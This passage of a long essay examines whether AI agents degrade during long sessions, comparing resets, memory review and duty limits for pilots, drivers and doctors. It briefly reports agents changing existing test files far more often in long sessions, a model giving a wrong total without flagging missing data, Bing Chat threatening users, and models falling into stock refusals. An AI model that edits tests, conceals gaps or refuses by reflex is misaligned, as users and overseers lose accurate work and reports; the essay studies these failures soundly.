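The best of the five models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 48.45%, and accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points from the first tenth of a job to the last. The drop isn't a reliable measure of fatigue, because the requests got harder. Models correctly answered 44.4% of requests that introduced something new, but only 22.2% of those that required returning to an earlier version of the analysis, and requests to return can't occur at the start of a job. An early mistake can also make later answers wrong even if the agent handles the later requests properly.

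This kind of inherited error was common. Xu and colleagues used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to classify 3,207 wrong answers, and checked samples by hand. Long-horizon errors, which come from mishandling earlier work, made up between 52% (GPT-5.4) and 69% (Kimi K2.6) of a model's failures. In the largest group, the current step was correct but used a wrong result from an earlier one. Agents also often applied the wrong version of a definition, and less often forgot relevant information.

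Late in a job, agents took 4.3 fewer steps per request than at the start. Xu and colleagues suggest that the agents were exploring and checking less, which would make early errors harder to catch. The drop could reflect a decline in effort, but an agent that has already built its tables also needs fewer steps to use them.

The reset experiment used only GPT-5.4 and left out five jobs on which the model had got at most one request right. The researchers cleared the notebook's variables and results once, partway through each remaining job. For a job of average length, their rule always set the reset at request 15. The agent kept the whole conversation history, so it could work out what it needed to rebuild.

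They then compared accuracy after the reset with accuracy on the same requests in an uninterrupted run. With a reset, accuracy rose slightly in jobs where the uninterrupted run got up to 70% of those requests right, but fell substantially in jobs where it got more than 70% right. Xu and colleagues conclude that a reset can clear a corrupted state but also destroys a good one.

Some of this pattern would appear even if the reset did nothing, because a run that went unusually badly or well partly through luck will tend to land closer to the job's average when repeated. Across three repeat runs, GPT-5.4's average over all 68 jobs varied by about 0.8 points, which implies very roughly 7 points on a single job if the jobs vary independently. Luck could therefore explain a slight gain, but it probably can't explain a substantial loss. Repeating each job without a reset would show how much of the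 change the reset causes.

The loss makes sense, since an agent with correct tables gains nothing from rebuilding them. The small gain is more surprising, given how many errors came from earlier results. It may have been small because those results were still in the conversation, where the agent could read them and make the same mistake again. The experiment did not test clearing the conversation, either alone or along with the reset.

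### Reviewing notes between sessions

A reset that clears the context makes the next session depend on notes, so a bad note can do lasting damage. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites an experiment in which an agent that only added to its notes scored 0.21 once the facts had changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

Some developers therefore have a model review its notes when it isn't working. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好* (2026), a Chinese news report, traces the idea to "sleep-time compute", a proposal from the company Letta and researchers at UC Berkeley. Anthropic launched its version, called "dreaming", as a research preview in May 2026 (*New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). The name comes from a comparison with the hippocampus, a part of the brain that replays recent experiences during sleep and helps turn them into lasting knowledge.

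Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a procedure in which a model reads the agent's stored notes and transcripts of past sessions, then writes a new set of notes. The model merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds patterns found across sessions. The old notes stay unchanged, so a developer can compare the two sets and reject the new one. The agent's weights don't change either, so the procedure can improve later sessions only by improving the notes.

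Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) explains the thinking behind the method, and news reports give some of the results. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026) recounts one example in which Claude, playing *Pokémon Red*, had written down the wrong location for a building, so it kept falling into the same trap and going in circles. A dream compared the note with the logs and corrected it, which let the agent get through, whereas an ordinary reset would have passed on the wrong note.

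This depends on the logs containing evidence against the note. On the simulated island described earlier, one agent had noted that jumping was useless for climbing. If it hardly jumped after that, its later logs would contain little evidence that a dream could use to change the note.

The same article compares Claude Sonnet 3.7, which wrote 413 notes and won one of the game's badges, with Claude Fable 5, which kept nine notes and won four. This comparison is weak evidence about note-keeping, because Fable 5 is a far more capable model and would probably have played better whatever notes it kept.

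A fairer comparison used one model, Opus 5, on 25 questions about company documents. According to PyTorchKR's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's post, answers met 61% of the marking criteria when the model could use both a search tool and a wiki (linked notes prepared in advance), and 53% with search alone. On another task, where a single document usually held the answer, the wiki gave no clear benefit. With only 25 questions, the 8-point difference is weak evidence that the wiki helps, and preparing and maintaining it takes extra computation.

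In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, Kumar (2026) reports that dreaming gave strong models no gain over searching their raw logs. Both Anthropic and Kumar's company, Hatchery, have products to sell, so independent tests would help. Kumar's result can be reconciled with Salle's, in which a saved transcript didn't help. An agent taking a memory test knows from the question what to search for, whereas an agent that has lost a rule gets no such prompt.

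### What a reset removes and what it passes on

The effect of a reset depends on where the cause of the decline is stored:

| Cause of the decline | Clearing the context | Restoring an earlier environment |
|---|---|---|
| Long or cluttered context | Removes it | No effect |
| Copying earlier mistakes or a drifted goal from the transcript | Removes the examples | No effect |
| Errors in files or data | Passes them on | Removes them, along with any good work done since |
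| Wrong beliefs in saved notes | Passes them on | Removes them only if the notes go back too |
| Faults from training | Passes them on | Passes them on |

Clearing the context is most like rest when the degradation comes from the first two causes. In Zhao's arithmetic experiment, the clearest example, the extra failures disappeared when the model received the second half as a new problem. The hourly resets that helped idle agents on the island may be another example.

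It can be hard to tell which row of the table applies. *The State of Context Engineering* (Breunig, 2026) describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro spent many hours in *Pokémon Red* looking for tea to give to a guard. The guard wants tea only in the 2004 remake, and in the original game he wants lemonade. Breunig calls this context poisoning, meaning that an error gets into the context and the model can't get past it. Clearing the context would remove the error, but the model had presumably learned about the tea from training texts about the remake, so a fresh session might well start looking for it again.

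A reset can also add problems that rest doesn't. People don't usually forget overnight what their employer told them not to do, but an agent can lose such a rule at any compaction or handover. It can also lose its only record of a mistake that is still in the files, a loss that did harm in the experiments by Pakhomov and colleagues. A well-designed harness would therefore check the work and save the user's instructions word for word before clearing anything.

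Developers could measure directly whether a reset helps more than it hurts, because a session can be copied. From the same point in a long job, one copy could carry on, another could compact its context, and a third could start with a fresh context and notes. If the third copy did best on the remaining steps, the old context was hurting performance more than it helped. If the first did best, the agent didn't need a reset at that point.

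## Should agents have limits on how long they may work?

A harness needs a rule for when to reset an agent. It could reset the agent when a monitor raises an alarm, but many of the monitors tested so far miss slow declines or raise false alarms. A duty limit is a simpler rule that ends or interrupts work after a set amount of it, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Transport regulators rely on duty limits for people partly because they have no objective way to measure fatigue either.

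### Pilots and truck drivers

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, limits airline pilots' working hours through its *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012), which took effect in January 2014. Before then, a pilot could in effect work 16 hours a day, at any time of day or night. The rule limits time at the controls to eight or nine hours, depending on when the pilot's duty begins. It also caps the duty period, which runs from reporting for work to parking the aircraft after the last flight. This cap is lower at night, and also on days with several flights because take-offs and landings are the most demanding part of the job. Before each duty period, the airline must give the pilot ten hours off, including a chance to sleep for eight.

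Truck drivers' limits depend less on circumstances. According to the *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations* from FMCSA, the agency that regulates trucks and buses, a truck driver may drive for up to 11 hours after 10 hours off duty. The driving must fall within 14 hours of starting work, and a long lunch doesn't extend that period. Drivers must also take a 30-minute break after eight hours of driving, and may not drive after 60 hours on duty in seven days or 70 in eight.

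The FAA originally wanted airlines to check each pilot for fatigue as well. Airlines objected that no scientific standard existed for such a check, and the FAA agreed and dropped the proposal. Pilots must still confirm in writing before each flight that they are fit for duty, and they must stop if they become too tired to continue safely.

Self-assessment alone would be a weak safeguard. The FAA's earlier guidance, *Basics of Aviation Fatigue* (2010), warns that people are often sleepier than they report, which is consistent with the Pennsylvania sleep experiment. The magazine *Flying* cites research from the mid-1990s in which truck drivers tended to rate themselves as more alert than their test results indicated. Some pilots also knowingly fly tired. In a survey of pilots at large operators in Alaska, 22% said they decided to fly fatigued weekly or monthly.

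Hours worked are a reasonable substitute for measuring impairment directly because long hours predict impairment in most people. According to the National Academies' *Hours-of-Service Regulations*, the truck and bus rules have two purposes, to limit time on task and to leave time for rest and sleep. Only the first purpose could apply to an agent, since an agent gains nothing from time off.

Both sets of rules make exceptions because stopping can be dangerous or expensive. A pilot can't stop work in mid-air, so the FAA allows extensions for unforeseen events. Truck drivers get up to two extra hours in adverse conditions. The FAA also exempted cargo flights, because compliance would have cost 306 million dollars, while preventing one fatal cargo crash was worth at most 33 million. Even for passenger flights, the estimated costs of 390 million dollars slightly exceeded the quantified benefits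 of 376 million in the FAA's base case, though its high estimate of the benefits was 716 million.

### Doctors' shifts and handovers

Medicine offers better evidence on whether such limits work, because researchers have tested them in randomised trials. The protocol for one of these trials, *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety*, describes how US limits on the hours of residents (doctors in specialist training) have changed. In 2003 their accrediting body limited them to 80 hours a week and 24 hours a shift, plus four hours to hand over patients safely. In 2011 it cut the maximum shift for first-year residents to 16 hours.

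The FIRST trial, published in 2016, randomly assigned 117 US surgical training programmes to standard or flexible limits on working hours. Flexible programmes could drop the limits on shift length and time off between shifts, but had to keep the 80-hour week. Among 138,691 patients, 9.1% died or had a serious complication in the flexible programmes and 9.0% in the standard ones. Residents under the standard rules more often reported leaving during an operation (13% against 7%) or handing over patients with unresolved problems (46% against 32%).

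The second large trial, iCOMPARE, made a similar comparison in 63 internal medicine programmes, and its patient safety results appeared in 2019. The share of patients who died within 30 days fell from 12.6% to 12.5% in the flexible programmes and from 12.7% to 12.2% in the standard ones. The researchers had decided in advance to accept flexible hours if they could rule out a disadvantage of more than one percentage point. The upper limit of their estimate was 0.93 points, so flexible hours passed, but the trial can't rule out almost one extra death per hundred patients.

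In 2017, after the FIRST trial, the accrediting body again allowed first-year residents to work shifts of 24 hours or more. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency on patients* (Daitch, Poran and Leibovici, 2025) reviewed 108 studies of shorter shifts. The randomised trials showed no significant effect on mortality, with a pooled risk ratio of 1.02. Across all study designs, the odds of death were 16% lower with shifts of 16 hours or less. I give the randomised trials more weight, because many of the other studies compared hospitals before and after a rule change, and treatment may also have improved over that time. When Daitch and colleagues left out studies lasting more than five years, the overall mortality benefit in non-surgical specialties disappeared.

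Fatigue alone doesn't explain these results, since a doctor in the 24th hour of a shift is surely more impaired than one in the 10th. Handovers are one plausible explanation, because shorter shifts mean that more patients pass from a doctor who knows them to one who doesn't. Daitch and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which the 2011 limits led to more handovers and lower perceived quality of care than the 2003 limits. But FIRST and iCOMPARE didn't measure how much harm handovers did, so they don't prove that handovers cancelled out the benefit of rest.

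Workload is another explanation. In a later trial, six US paediatric intensive care units each tried schedules with shifts of 24 hours or more and schedules with shifts of at most 16 hours. On the shorter shifts, residents slept almost four hours more per week but made more serious errors, 97.1 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79.0. Each resident also had more patients, 8.8 on average instead of 6.7. When the researchers adjusted for this, the difference in errors was no longer significant. At one unit, residents made fewer errors on the shorter shifts.

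If handovers cause harm, improving them should reduce it. Between 2011 and 2013, nine children's hospitals in the US and Canada introduced a handover method called I-PASS. The name stands for the five things to cover: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the synthesis, the incoming doctor restates the main points so that the outgoing doctor can correct them.

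Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions after the change in handovers, and cases of preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Spoken handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient. The study had no control group, so other improvements may have contributed. But unpreventable harm hardly changed, as one would expect if better handovers were responsible.

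An agent could use the same final step. Before the harness closes the old session, a fresh copy could read the notes and restate the task, the unfinished work and the user's prohibitions, and the old session could correct any mistakes. This would take two extra calls to the model. It would not catch the old session's own false beliefs, such as those that some of the island agents had put in their notes.

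### Machines that need restarting

Engineers set similar limits for ordinary software. In 1995 Yennun Huang and colleagues at AT&T described how programs that run for a long time can deteriorate even though their code never changes. Such programs may fail to release memory they no longer need, leave files locked or accumulate rounding errors. Huang's team proposed "software rejuvenation", which means stopping a program at a convenient time, clearing its internal state and restarting it. A planned restart also interrupts the service, but it usually does less harm than an unexpected crash because it can be scheduled for when few people are using the program.

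The best-known failure of this kind happened in the 1991 Gulf War, with a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second, then multiplied by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, and the computer kept only 24 of them, so each tenth of a second added an error of about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours of continuous running, the error was

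3,600,000 tenths of a second × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

An incoming Scud missile travels more than 500 metres in that time. The battery looked for the missile in the wrong part of the sky and never fired, and the Scud killed 28 American soldiers. A restart, which took about a minute, would have reset the clock. Four days earlier, the Army had warned Patriot crews that very long running times could cause problems, without saying how long was too long. The corrected software arrived the day after the attack.

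In 2015 the FAA ordered airlines to switch the Boeing 787's electrical power off and on again at least every 120 days. A counter in the software that controls the aircraft's generators would overflow after 248 days of continuous power, and if all the control units had started together, the aircraft could lose all its AC power at once. A signed 32-bit counter overflows at 2^31, which takes about 248 days if it counts hundredths of a second.

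Both limits were stopgaps until engineers could fix the software. They were easy to justify because the engineers knew what caused the problem, could calculate when it would become dangerous, and lost almost nothing by restarting.

Microsoft had much less evidence when it limited conversations with Bing Chat, the chatbot it added to its search engine in February 2023. In some long conversations, Bing Chat declared its love for users or threatened them. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could make it repetitive or provoke replies in an unintended tone. On 17 February the company capped sessions at five turns, after which users had to start a new topic with an empty context.

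Microsoft didn't publish any measurements showing that conversations became unsafe after five turns. But it said most people found their answer within five turns, so the cap took little away from most users. It raised the limit to six turns within days and to 30 by June. The work on persona drift suggests that what users said may have mattered more than how long they talked, but a short session also gives a user less time to push a chatbot out of character.

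### How long should a session be?

A simple model shows what a good limit depends on. Suppose that an agent's error rate starts at a and rises by b with each step, so that it is a + bt at step t. Each reset also causes c extra errors on average, because the new session lacks something the old one knew. If the harness resets the agent every T steps, then

errors per session = aT + bT²/2 + c

Dividing by T gives

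errors per step = a + bT/2 + c/T

Longer sessions increase the middle term, which is the damage from decline, and reduce the last one, which is the damage from resets. The total is smallest when the two are equal:

T = √(2c/b)

Suppose that b is one in a million and c is 0.02, or one extra error for every 50 resets. The best session length is then √(0.04 ÷ 0.000001) = 200 steps. If a is 0.001, these are the expected errors for different limits:

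| Steps between resets | Errors from decline | Errors from resets | All errors per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 14.25 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 12.5 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 15.2 |
| 2,000 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 20.1 |

The exact limit matters little, since sessions half or twice the ideal length increase the total by only about 4%. The limit depends on the square root of b, so an estimate of b that is wrong by a factor of four only doubles or halves it. But a limit of 50 steps is almost as bad as one of 1,000, so a cautious designer can't simply choose a very short one.

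If better handover notes cut c from 0.02 to 0.005, the best length falls to 100 steps, and the combined errors from decline and resets fall from 2.0 to 1.0 per 10,000 steps.

Scheduled resets only do harm if b is zero, which removes the middle term, or if the error rate falls as the agent becomes familiar with a project. The evidence on whether agents' failure rates rise during real work is mixed, so b could be zero for many of them. The harm from a reset, c, was clearly above zero for GPT-5.3-Codex, which did worse with frequent compaction.

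Scheduled resets can also be pointless when the error rate rises and then levels off, as Dongre, Rossi and colleagues found for drift. Suppose the rate climbs from 0.001 towards 0.0012 errors per step, with the remaining gap shrinking by 2% at each step. A reset prevents at most 0.0002 ÷ 0.02 = 0.01 errors on average, however long the next session is. If each reset does as much harm as 0.02 errors, that harm always outweighs the benefit, and the agent should never be reset.

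However, b can be above zero even if an agent doesn't tire. Suppose it has a constant one-in-a-million chance per step of breaking down like the worst vending machine agents, and gets everything wrong from then on. The chance that it has already broken down is about one in a million after one step and 200 in a million after 200, so its average error rate rises by one in a million per step, as in the table. The resets limit how long a breakdown lasts but don't make one less likely, so a monitor that spots breakdowns would work better.

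The weakest assumption is that every reset carries the same penalty. In Serval's experiment, the sixfold rise in errors at spotting duplicate codes implies a b of roughly 0.000046 and, with c still at 0.02, a best session length of about 30 steps. But after a reset without a list of earlier codes, the model couldn't recognise duplicates of codes from before the reset, so resetting after a longer session would lose more codes.

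A reset also does more harm in the middle of a delicate change, such as moving a database, than just after the agent has tested and saved its work. A harness should therefore treat T as a target and wait for the next safe stopping point, much as the FAA lets a crew finish its flight.

Measuring b takes a lot of data when errors are rare. In the example, the error rate rises only from 0.0010 to 0.0012 over 200 steps. An experimenter would need about 430,000 steps at each point to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. By the thousandth step the rate would have doubled, so comparing it with the first would take about 24,000 steps at each point. A large provider could collect that much data from its logs, but the comparison would work only if the provider could tell which steps were wrong and the late steps were no harder than the early ones.

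### What should the limit count?

Regulators limit working hours because a person's body changes as the hours pass. Hours are a poor unit for an agent because a faster server fits more steps into each hour, and an agent that spends three hours waiting for a program to finish hasn't changed. A limit in hours makes more sense as a way to ensure that a person looks at the work regularly.

The other candidates are closer to the likely causes of decline:

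| What the limit counts | Cause it tracks best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the context | Dilution and clutter | Ignores content, although distractors do more harm than blank space |
| Steps | Repeated chances to make a mistake or break down | Counts reading a file the same as deleting one |
| Observed errors | Self-conditioning | Misses errors that nobody detects |

Tokens are the easiest unit to count, and many harnesses already compact the context when it is nearly full. But that threshold is based on how much fits, and performance may start to fall at a different point. Cognition set a much lower cap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to counter that model's habit of rushing, and a different model might not need it.

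A limit based on observed errors doesn't interrupt an agent that is doing well. For example, a harness might reset an agent after three failed attempts at the same repair. The new session should still get a note of what failed. Undetected errors are the bigger difficulty, because an agent that has stopped checking its work will report fewer errors.

### Fixed limits or warning signs?

An error count is one kind of condition-based limit, which triggers a reset when something looks wrong instead of after a fixed amount of work. In the model above, the harness should ideally reset the agent when its current error rate rises above the long-run average, including errors caused by resets. In the example, this happens at step 200, when both rates are 0.0012. If agents decline at different speeds, this rule would let those that decline slowly run longer and reset the others sooner.

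Real monitors measure the error rate only indirectly, and their false alarms add errors when each one causes a reset. Suppose a useless monitor sounds at random on 1% of steps, so sessions last 100 steps on average. With the numbers above, its resets would cause 2.0 errors per 10,000 steps, and decline would cause another 1.0 because some sessions run much longer than average. The total of 3.0 compares with 2.5 for a fixed limit of 100 steps and 2.0 for a fixed limit of 200. A monitor therefore has to be considerably better than chance before it outperforms a fixed limit.

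A fixed limit works better than monitoring when decline is gradual and predictable but hard to see, and resetting causes little disruption. The Patriot battery met all of these conditions. Monitoring makes more sense when failures are sudden and visible, as when an agent starts reporting its daily fee to the FBI. A harness can also combine a monitor for sudden failures with a generous cap in case the monitor misses something.

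The FAA's rule already combines the two approaches. An airline can deviate from the standard hour limits if it runs a fatigue risk management system, a programme for monitoring and reducing fatigue, and convinces the FAA that this is at least as safe as following the limits. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, regards such programmes as a supplement to hour limits, not a replacement.

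I don't know of any AI laboratory, technical standard or regulator that limits how long an agent may work on the grounds that it deteriorates, although companies may have unpublished internal rules. A regulator could copy the FAA's arrangement by setting a default cap and allowing longer sessions for operators whose records show no rise in errors. It would first need evidence for the default cap. The FAA had decades of sleep research to draw on when it wrote its tables, but no comparable measurements exist yet for agents doing ordinary work.

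## Where does the comparison with fatigue fail?

Limits on working hours make sense for pilots and truck drivers because long waking hours impair people and sleep restores them. Agents differ from people on both points and several others, and most of these differences change how someone should run an agent.

### Breaks don't help

A break changes nothing inside an agent. If the agent behaves differently afterwards, the harness or the outside world must have changed something during the break.

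Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes such a case. On 26 March 2026 the company changed its coding tool, Claude Code, to delete the model's older reasoning from any session that had been idle for over an hour. The engineers meant this to happen once, to make resuming cheaper, but a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive and made odd choices of tools. The engineers fixed the bug on 10 April.

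These agents got worse because they had been left idle. A manager who mistook the symptoms for fatigue might have ordered more breaks, which would have triggered the bug in more sessions. A log of everything the harness does to the context would have been more useful than a record of hours worked.

### A session can be copied

Besides comparing a saved session with a fresh copy, engineers can replace one part of an agent at a time to find the fault.

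Zhu and colleagues do this with agents' memories in AgingBench, asking the same questions under three conditions. In the first, the agent uses its own stored memories and its own search. In the second, the software hands it the relevant stored items, so a poor search can't cause errors. In the third, it gets the passages of the original conversations that state the facts, so poor note-taking can't cause errors either. If A1, A2 and A3 are the accuracies, then

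search errors = A2 − A1

note-taking errors = A3 − A2

reasoning errors = 1 − A3

Suppose the accuracies are 60%, 85% and 95%. Search then accounts for 25 points of error, note-taking for 10 and reasoning for 5, so the engineer should start with the search. Zhu and colleagues treat these figures as a guide to where to look, not as an exact breakdown of the errors. Even this approximate test is impossible with a tired patient, because a doctor can't replace the patient's memory with a rested one to see whether the mistakes stop.

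An engineer can also restore a session to an earlier point, but only the parts that the harness controls, so any emails the agent has sent remain sent. If the context is restored but the files aren't, the agent's record no longer matches its work, which caused harm in the experiments by Pakhomov and colleagues.

### There is no debt to repay

In the Pennsylvania sleep experiment, people's lapses rose with the total extra time they had spent awake over two weeks. This buildup is one reason to cap truck drivers' hours per week as well as per day. An agent that starts a new session on Friday is in the same condition as on Monday, apart from what it finds in its files and notes. A weekly cap would therefore count hours that have no effect on it.

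The files can do harm, though. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) had agents work as personal assistants on a simulated phone, doing up to 20 tasks in one session. One agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, then reused it in later tasks without checking whether there were more. In 1,574 runs that used scripts to page through records, 77.2% of those with a fixed stopping point succeeded, compared with 86.7% of those that checked whether the list was complete. The comparison doesn't adjust for the model or the task, so the scripts may not explain the whole difference.

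An agent could write a faulty script in its first ten minutes, when a human worker would still be fresh. Limiting the agent's hours wouldn't prevent the resulting damage, but requiring it to test old scripts before reusing them might.

### One ability can fail alone

Fatigue affects people's abilities unevenly too, so this difference is one of degree. But it would be odd for a tired person to show the pattern in Serval's experiment, where a model got much worse at spotting duplicates but never miscounted.

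*ASIWorld* (2026) describes another uneven pattern, in agents playing a survival game. Most eventually recovered from errors that the game reported, but they did worse at details that didn't trigger an error message, even when they had read the instructions early on. Explicit progress counters seemed to keep agents on track during long loops, but agents tended to forget final steps that had no counter. The evaluation didn't compare these agents with fresh copies, so some might have missed the same steps even without a long run behind them.

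If abilities fail separately, an agent could pass a general fitness test, like the vigilance test for people, while failing at the one thing its job requires. The remedy can also be narrower than a reset. For example, if the agent forgets a step, adding a counter for that step might be enough.

### Forty tasks without a reset

The people in the sleep experiment didn't adapt to short nights, but training might stop agents from getting worse during long sessions. If it can, their decline is a flaw of particular models rather than an effect of work itself. Some evidence supports this, since planted mistakes didn't affect the Qwen3 reasoning models and Claude's habit of rushing largely disappeared in the next model. Developers change many things between models, though, so neither case isolates the effect of training.

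Froger and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested it directly. They first measured how existing models cope without resets. Besides the assistant tasks, they used 420 software repairs from a benchmark called SWE-Bench Pro, with up to 40 repairs in a session. Before each repair, the harness set the project's code to the correct starting version, while the conversation and the agent's own files carried over. The agents also did every task in a fresh session, so the comparison holds difficulty constant. Each agent tried every repair three times in each condition:

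| Model | Average success, fresh → long session | Solved on all three tries, fresh → long session |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.0% → 50.2% | 44.0% → 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.8% → 53.6% | 44.5% → 36.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 50.4% → 44.3% | 41.2% → 30.5% |

Only DeepSeek clearly got worse on average. Each try in a long session follows a different history, so results should vary more between tries even if the agent is no worse. That could explain the last column, which Froger and colleagues read as a loss of reliability in all three models.

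All three models also did less work per task, writing 20 to 60% fewer tokens. On the assistant tasks, this drop began with the second task, and success showed no clear link to a task's place in the session, which fits poorly with fatigue. Opus and GPT-5.4 opened fewer files during repairs with almost no loss of accuracy, as a person already familiar with the code might. DeepSeek cut its effort further and changed existing test files about ten times as often as in fresh sessions.

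These sessions had a context window of 200,000 tokens, and the harness summarised older history as the window filled. When Froger and colleagues let the context grow to about 900,000 tokens instead, all three models did worse on the repairs.

### Training for long sessions

Muse Glimmer-30B, a smaller model from Meta, did much worse, and of all the models in the study it behaved most like a tired worker. Its success rate on the repairs was 45.8% in fresh sessions and 25.6% in long ones. As a session went on, it solved fewer problems, almost stopped running tests, and more often submitted no change.

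To train it, Froger and colleagues saved sessions that had reached roughly 100,000 tokens, including all their failures. From each saved session, eight copies of the model attempted the same next six tasks, and the training reinforced whatever the more successful copies had done. The reward for each task except the last was

reward = 0.85 × score on this task + 0.15 × average score on the later tasks

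A shortcut that spoils later work therefore costs the model something, although this part of the reward turned out to add only a little. The researchers call the method sequential reinforcement learning. They also tried versions without the old history, or with one task at a time, always using the same 9,600 assistant tasks. None of the training involved software, but the researchers tested all the versions on the software repairs:

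| Training | Fresh sessions | Long sessions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 25.6% | 20.2 |
| Single tasks, no old history | 46.3% | 24.4% | 21.9 |
| Single tasks after an old history | 47.6% | 41.3% | 6.3 |
| Six tasks in a row, no old history | 47.6% | 36.9% | 10.7 |
| Six tasks in a row after an old history | 48.0% | 42.0% | 6.0 |

Ordinary training on single tasks didn't help in long sessions. Nearly all the improvement came from practice with a long, messy history, and adding a run of six tasks mainly made the model more efficient. In long sessions, the fully trained model ran 2.7 rounds of tests per repair, up from about 1.1, but still wrote only about half as much as in fresh sessions.

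Training could therefore remove most of this model's decline. A gap of 6 points remained, about the same as DeepSeek's, and nobody knows whether more training would close it. Froger and colleagues trained only one model, and they didn't separate the effects of bad beliefs, lost information and reduced effort. Some skills may also be harder to teach this way. In a small feasibility test in *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), rewards taught a language model the immediate task within the available budget, but not the running count it also needed.

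A duty limit for AI agents would need fresh measurements for every new model. Limits on pilots' hours don't have to be revised for each new group of pilots, because people's need for sleep doesn't change from year to year.

### Ageing software, distraction and bad notes

Other comparisons may fit the same facts better. An agent might be more like a program that needs restarting, a person working in a noisy room, or a clerk using an out-of-date price list.

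Software ageing has the same basic structure as agent degradation, because the code stays the same while other things accumulate, and a restart clears some of them. The comparison also explains why idle time doesn't help. But the usual symptoms of software ageing are growing memory use and, in some programs, slower responses, as *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (2026) reports. A degraded agent more often responds at normal speed with a wrong answer.

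Zhu and colleagues prefer the word "aging" and apply it to four different problems in agents' memories. Facts get lost when the agent rewrites its notes, similar facts crowd out the right one, outdated facts survive an update, and knowledge disappears when somebody swaps the model. The last two depend on events more than on age. The problems also need different repairs. With GPT-6 Luna, a memory made of summaries lost 56% of the facts by the fiftieth conversation. A searchable store of the original conversations lost none, but searches increasingly failed to return the right fact. No memory system did best on all four problems.

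Distraction, unlike fatigue, explains why text that nearly answers a question does more harm than unrelated text, and why the harm appears as soon as a researcher inserts the text. But distraction can't account for results in which the model ignores nothing and concentrates on a false statement.

Bad notes can lead an agent to one particular mistake, whereas tired people would probably make more varied mistakes. *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) tested small models that had to choose an action using notes that included an outdated conclusion. When the notes for a model with 1.7 billion parameters repeated that conclusion 32 times, its accuracy was 15 points lower than without the outdated notes (95% interval: 3 to 28 points). With neutral text of the same length, accuracy was 33 points higher, presumably because other notes were useful, so length alone can't explain the harm. Across four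 models with up to 8 billion parameters, between 94% and 100% of the wrong choices were the one that the outdated notes recommended.

Missing notes can have a similar effect. In *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026), models had to add up earlier results after some of them had dropped out of the context. In one example, the correct answer was 6,392, but GPT-5.6 answered 3,090 without mentioning that a number was missing. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same wrong answer but listed the results it still had, which made the gap plain. Later steps that used the wrong total could then be wrong even if their arithmetic was correct.

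None of the comparisons fits every finding in the research:

| Finding | Best comparison | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Near-answers do more harm than unrelated text | Distraction | The harm depends on content and needs no earlier work |
| A model keeps counting from a planted wrong number | Bad notes | It still adds one correctly each time |
| Agents reuse scripts that miss some records | Bad notes | The fault may date from the start of the session |
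| Small models do worse even when they can't access the filler text | None | There is nothing to be distracted or misled by, and no work has taken place |
| A model makes more mistakes late in a list of separate sums | Fatigue | The sums are alike and don't depend on each other |
| Muse Glimmer-30B almost stops testing its repairs | Fatigue | Effort and success both fall as the session goes on |

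Bad notes explain the widest range of failures in realistic work. The comparison with fatigue fits the last two rows best, but only partly, because a fresh start removed the extra arithmetic errors in a related version of Zhao's task and training restored much of the testing.

### Is "fatigue" a useful word?

The best argument for the word "fatigue" is that it draws attention to an agent's condition at a particular moment. Most benchmarks test agents in fresh sessions, so their scores don't show whether an agent is still reliable after six hours. Someone who thinks an agent might be tired will want to check. Marwah and colleagues defend "cognitive fatigue" on roughly these grounds, but acknowledge that the term is only an analogy.

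The word "fatigue" also wrongly suggests that an agent can recover by stopping, as people do. The pause in the earlier demonstration by Marwah and colleagues could change a model's next step only because it included a self-check, which adds text to the context.

Calling a degraded state "fatigue" can also hide its cause. Marwah and colleagues found that Llama-2-13B-Chat tended to fall into stock refusals and called this "safety fatigue", but a model that refuses because of its training could do so in its first reply. When users complained about Claude Code, the causes included the bug in idle sessions, but Anthropic had also lowered the default reasoning effort and later added an instruction to write less. Both changes could affect a session from its first minute. Together, the three problems looked like one broad decline, and the engineers had to find and undo each separately.

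The term "degraded state" draws attention to the agent's condition as well as "fatigue" does, without suggesting a particular cure. It is less vivid, so it is less likely to persuade a busy company to monitor its agents, but it is the better term when deciding what to do after a monitor raises an alarm.

### When a model says it is tired

The word "fatigue" also suggests an experience, and models sometimes write as if they had one. In the middle of a copying test, Qwen3-8B wrote that it needed to chill out. Claude has a related habit of telling users to go to sleep. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, reports that hundreds of people had noticed this, including one who often got the advice at about 8:30 in the morning. Sam McAllister, an Anthropic employee, called it "a bit of a character tic". Jan Liphardt, a bioengineer at Stanford, suggested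 that the model was repeating phrases used in similar situations in its training texts.

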